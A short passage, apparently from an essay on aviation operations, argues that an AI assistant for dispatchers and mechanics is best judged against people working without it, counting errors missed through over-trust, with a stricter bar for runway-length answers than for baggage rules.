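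In most proposed uses, a dispatcher or mechanic would still make the decision, so it is fairer to compare people who have the assistant with people who don't than to compare a person with a model. The comparison should include the errors people stop catching because they trust the assistant. For baggage rules, fewer errors overall would be a good enough reason to adopt it. For runway lengths, the airline should also have to show how many flights a single wrong answer could affect and what would keep that answer from being used.
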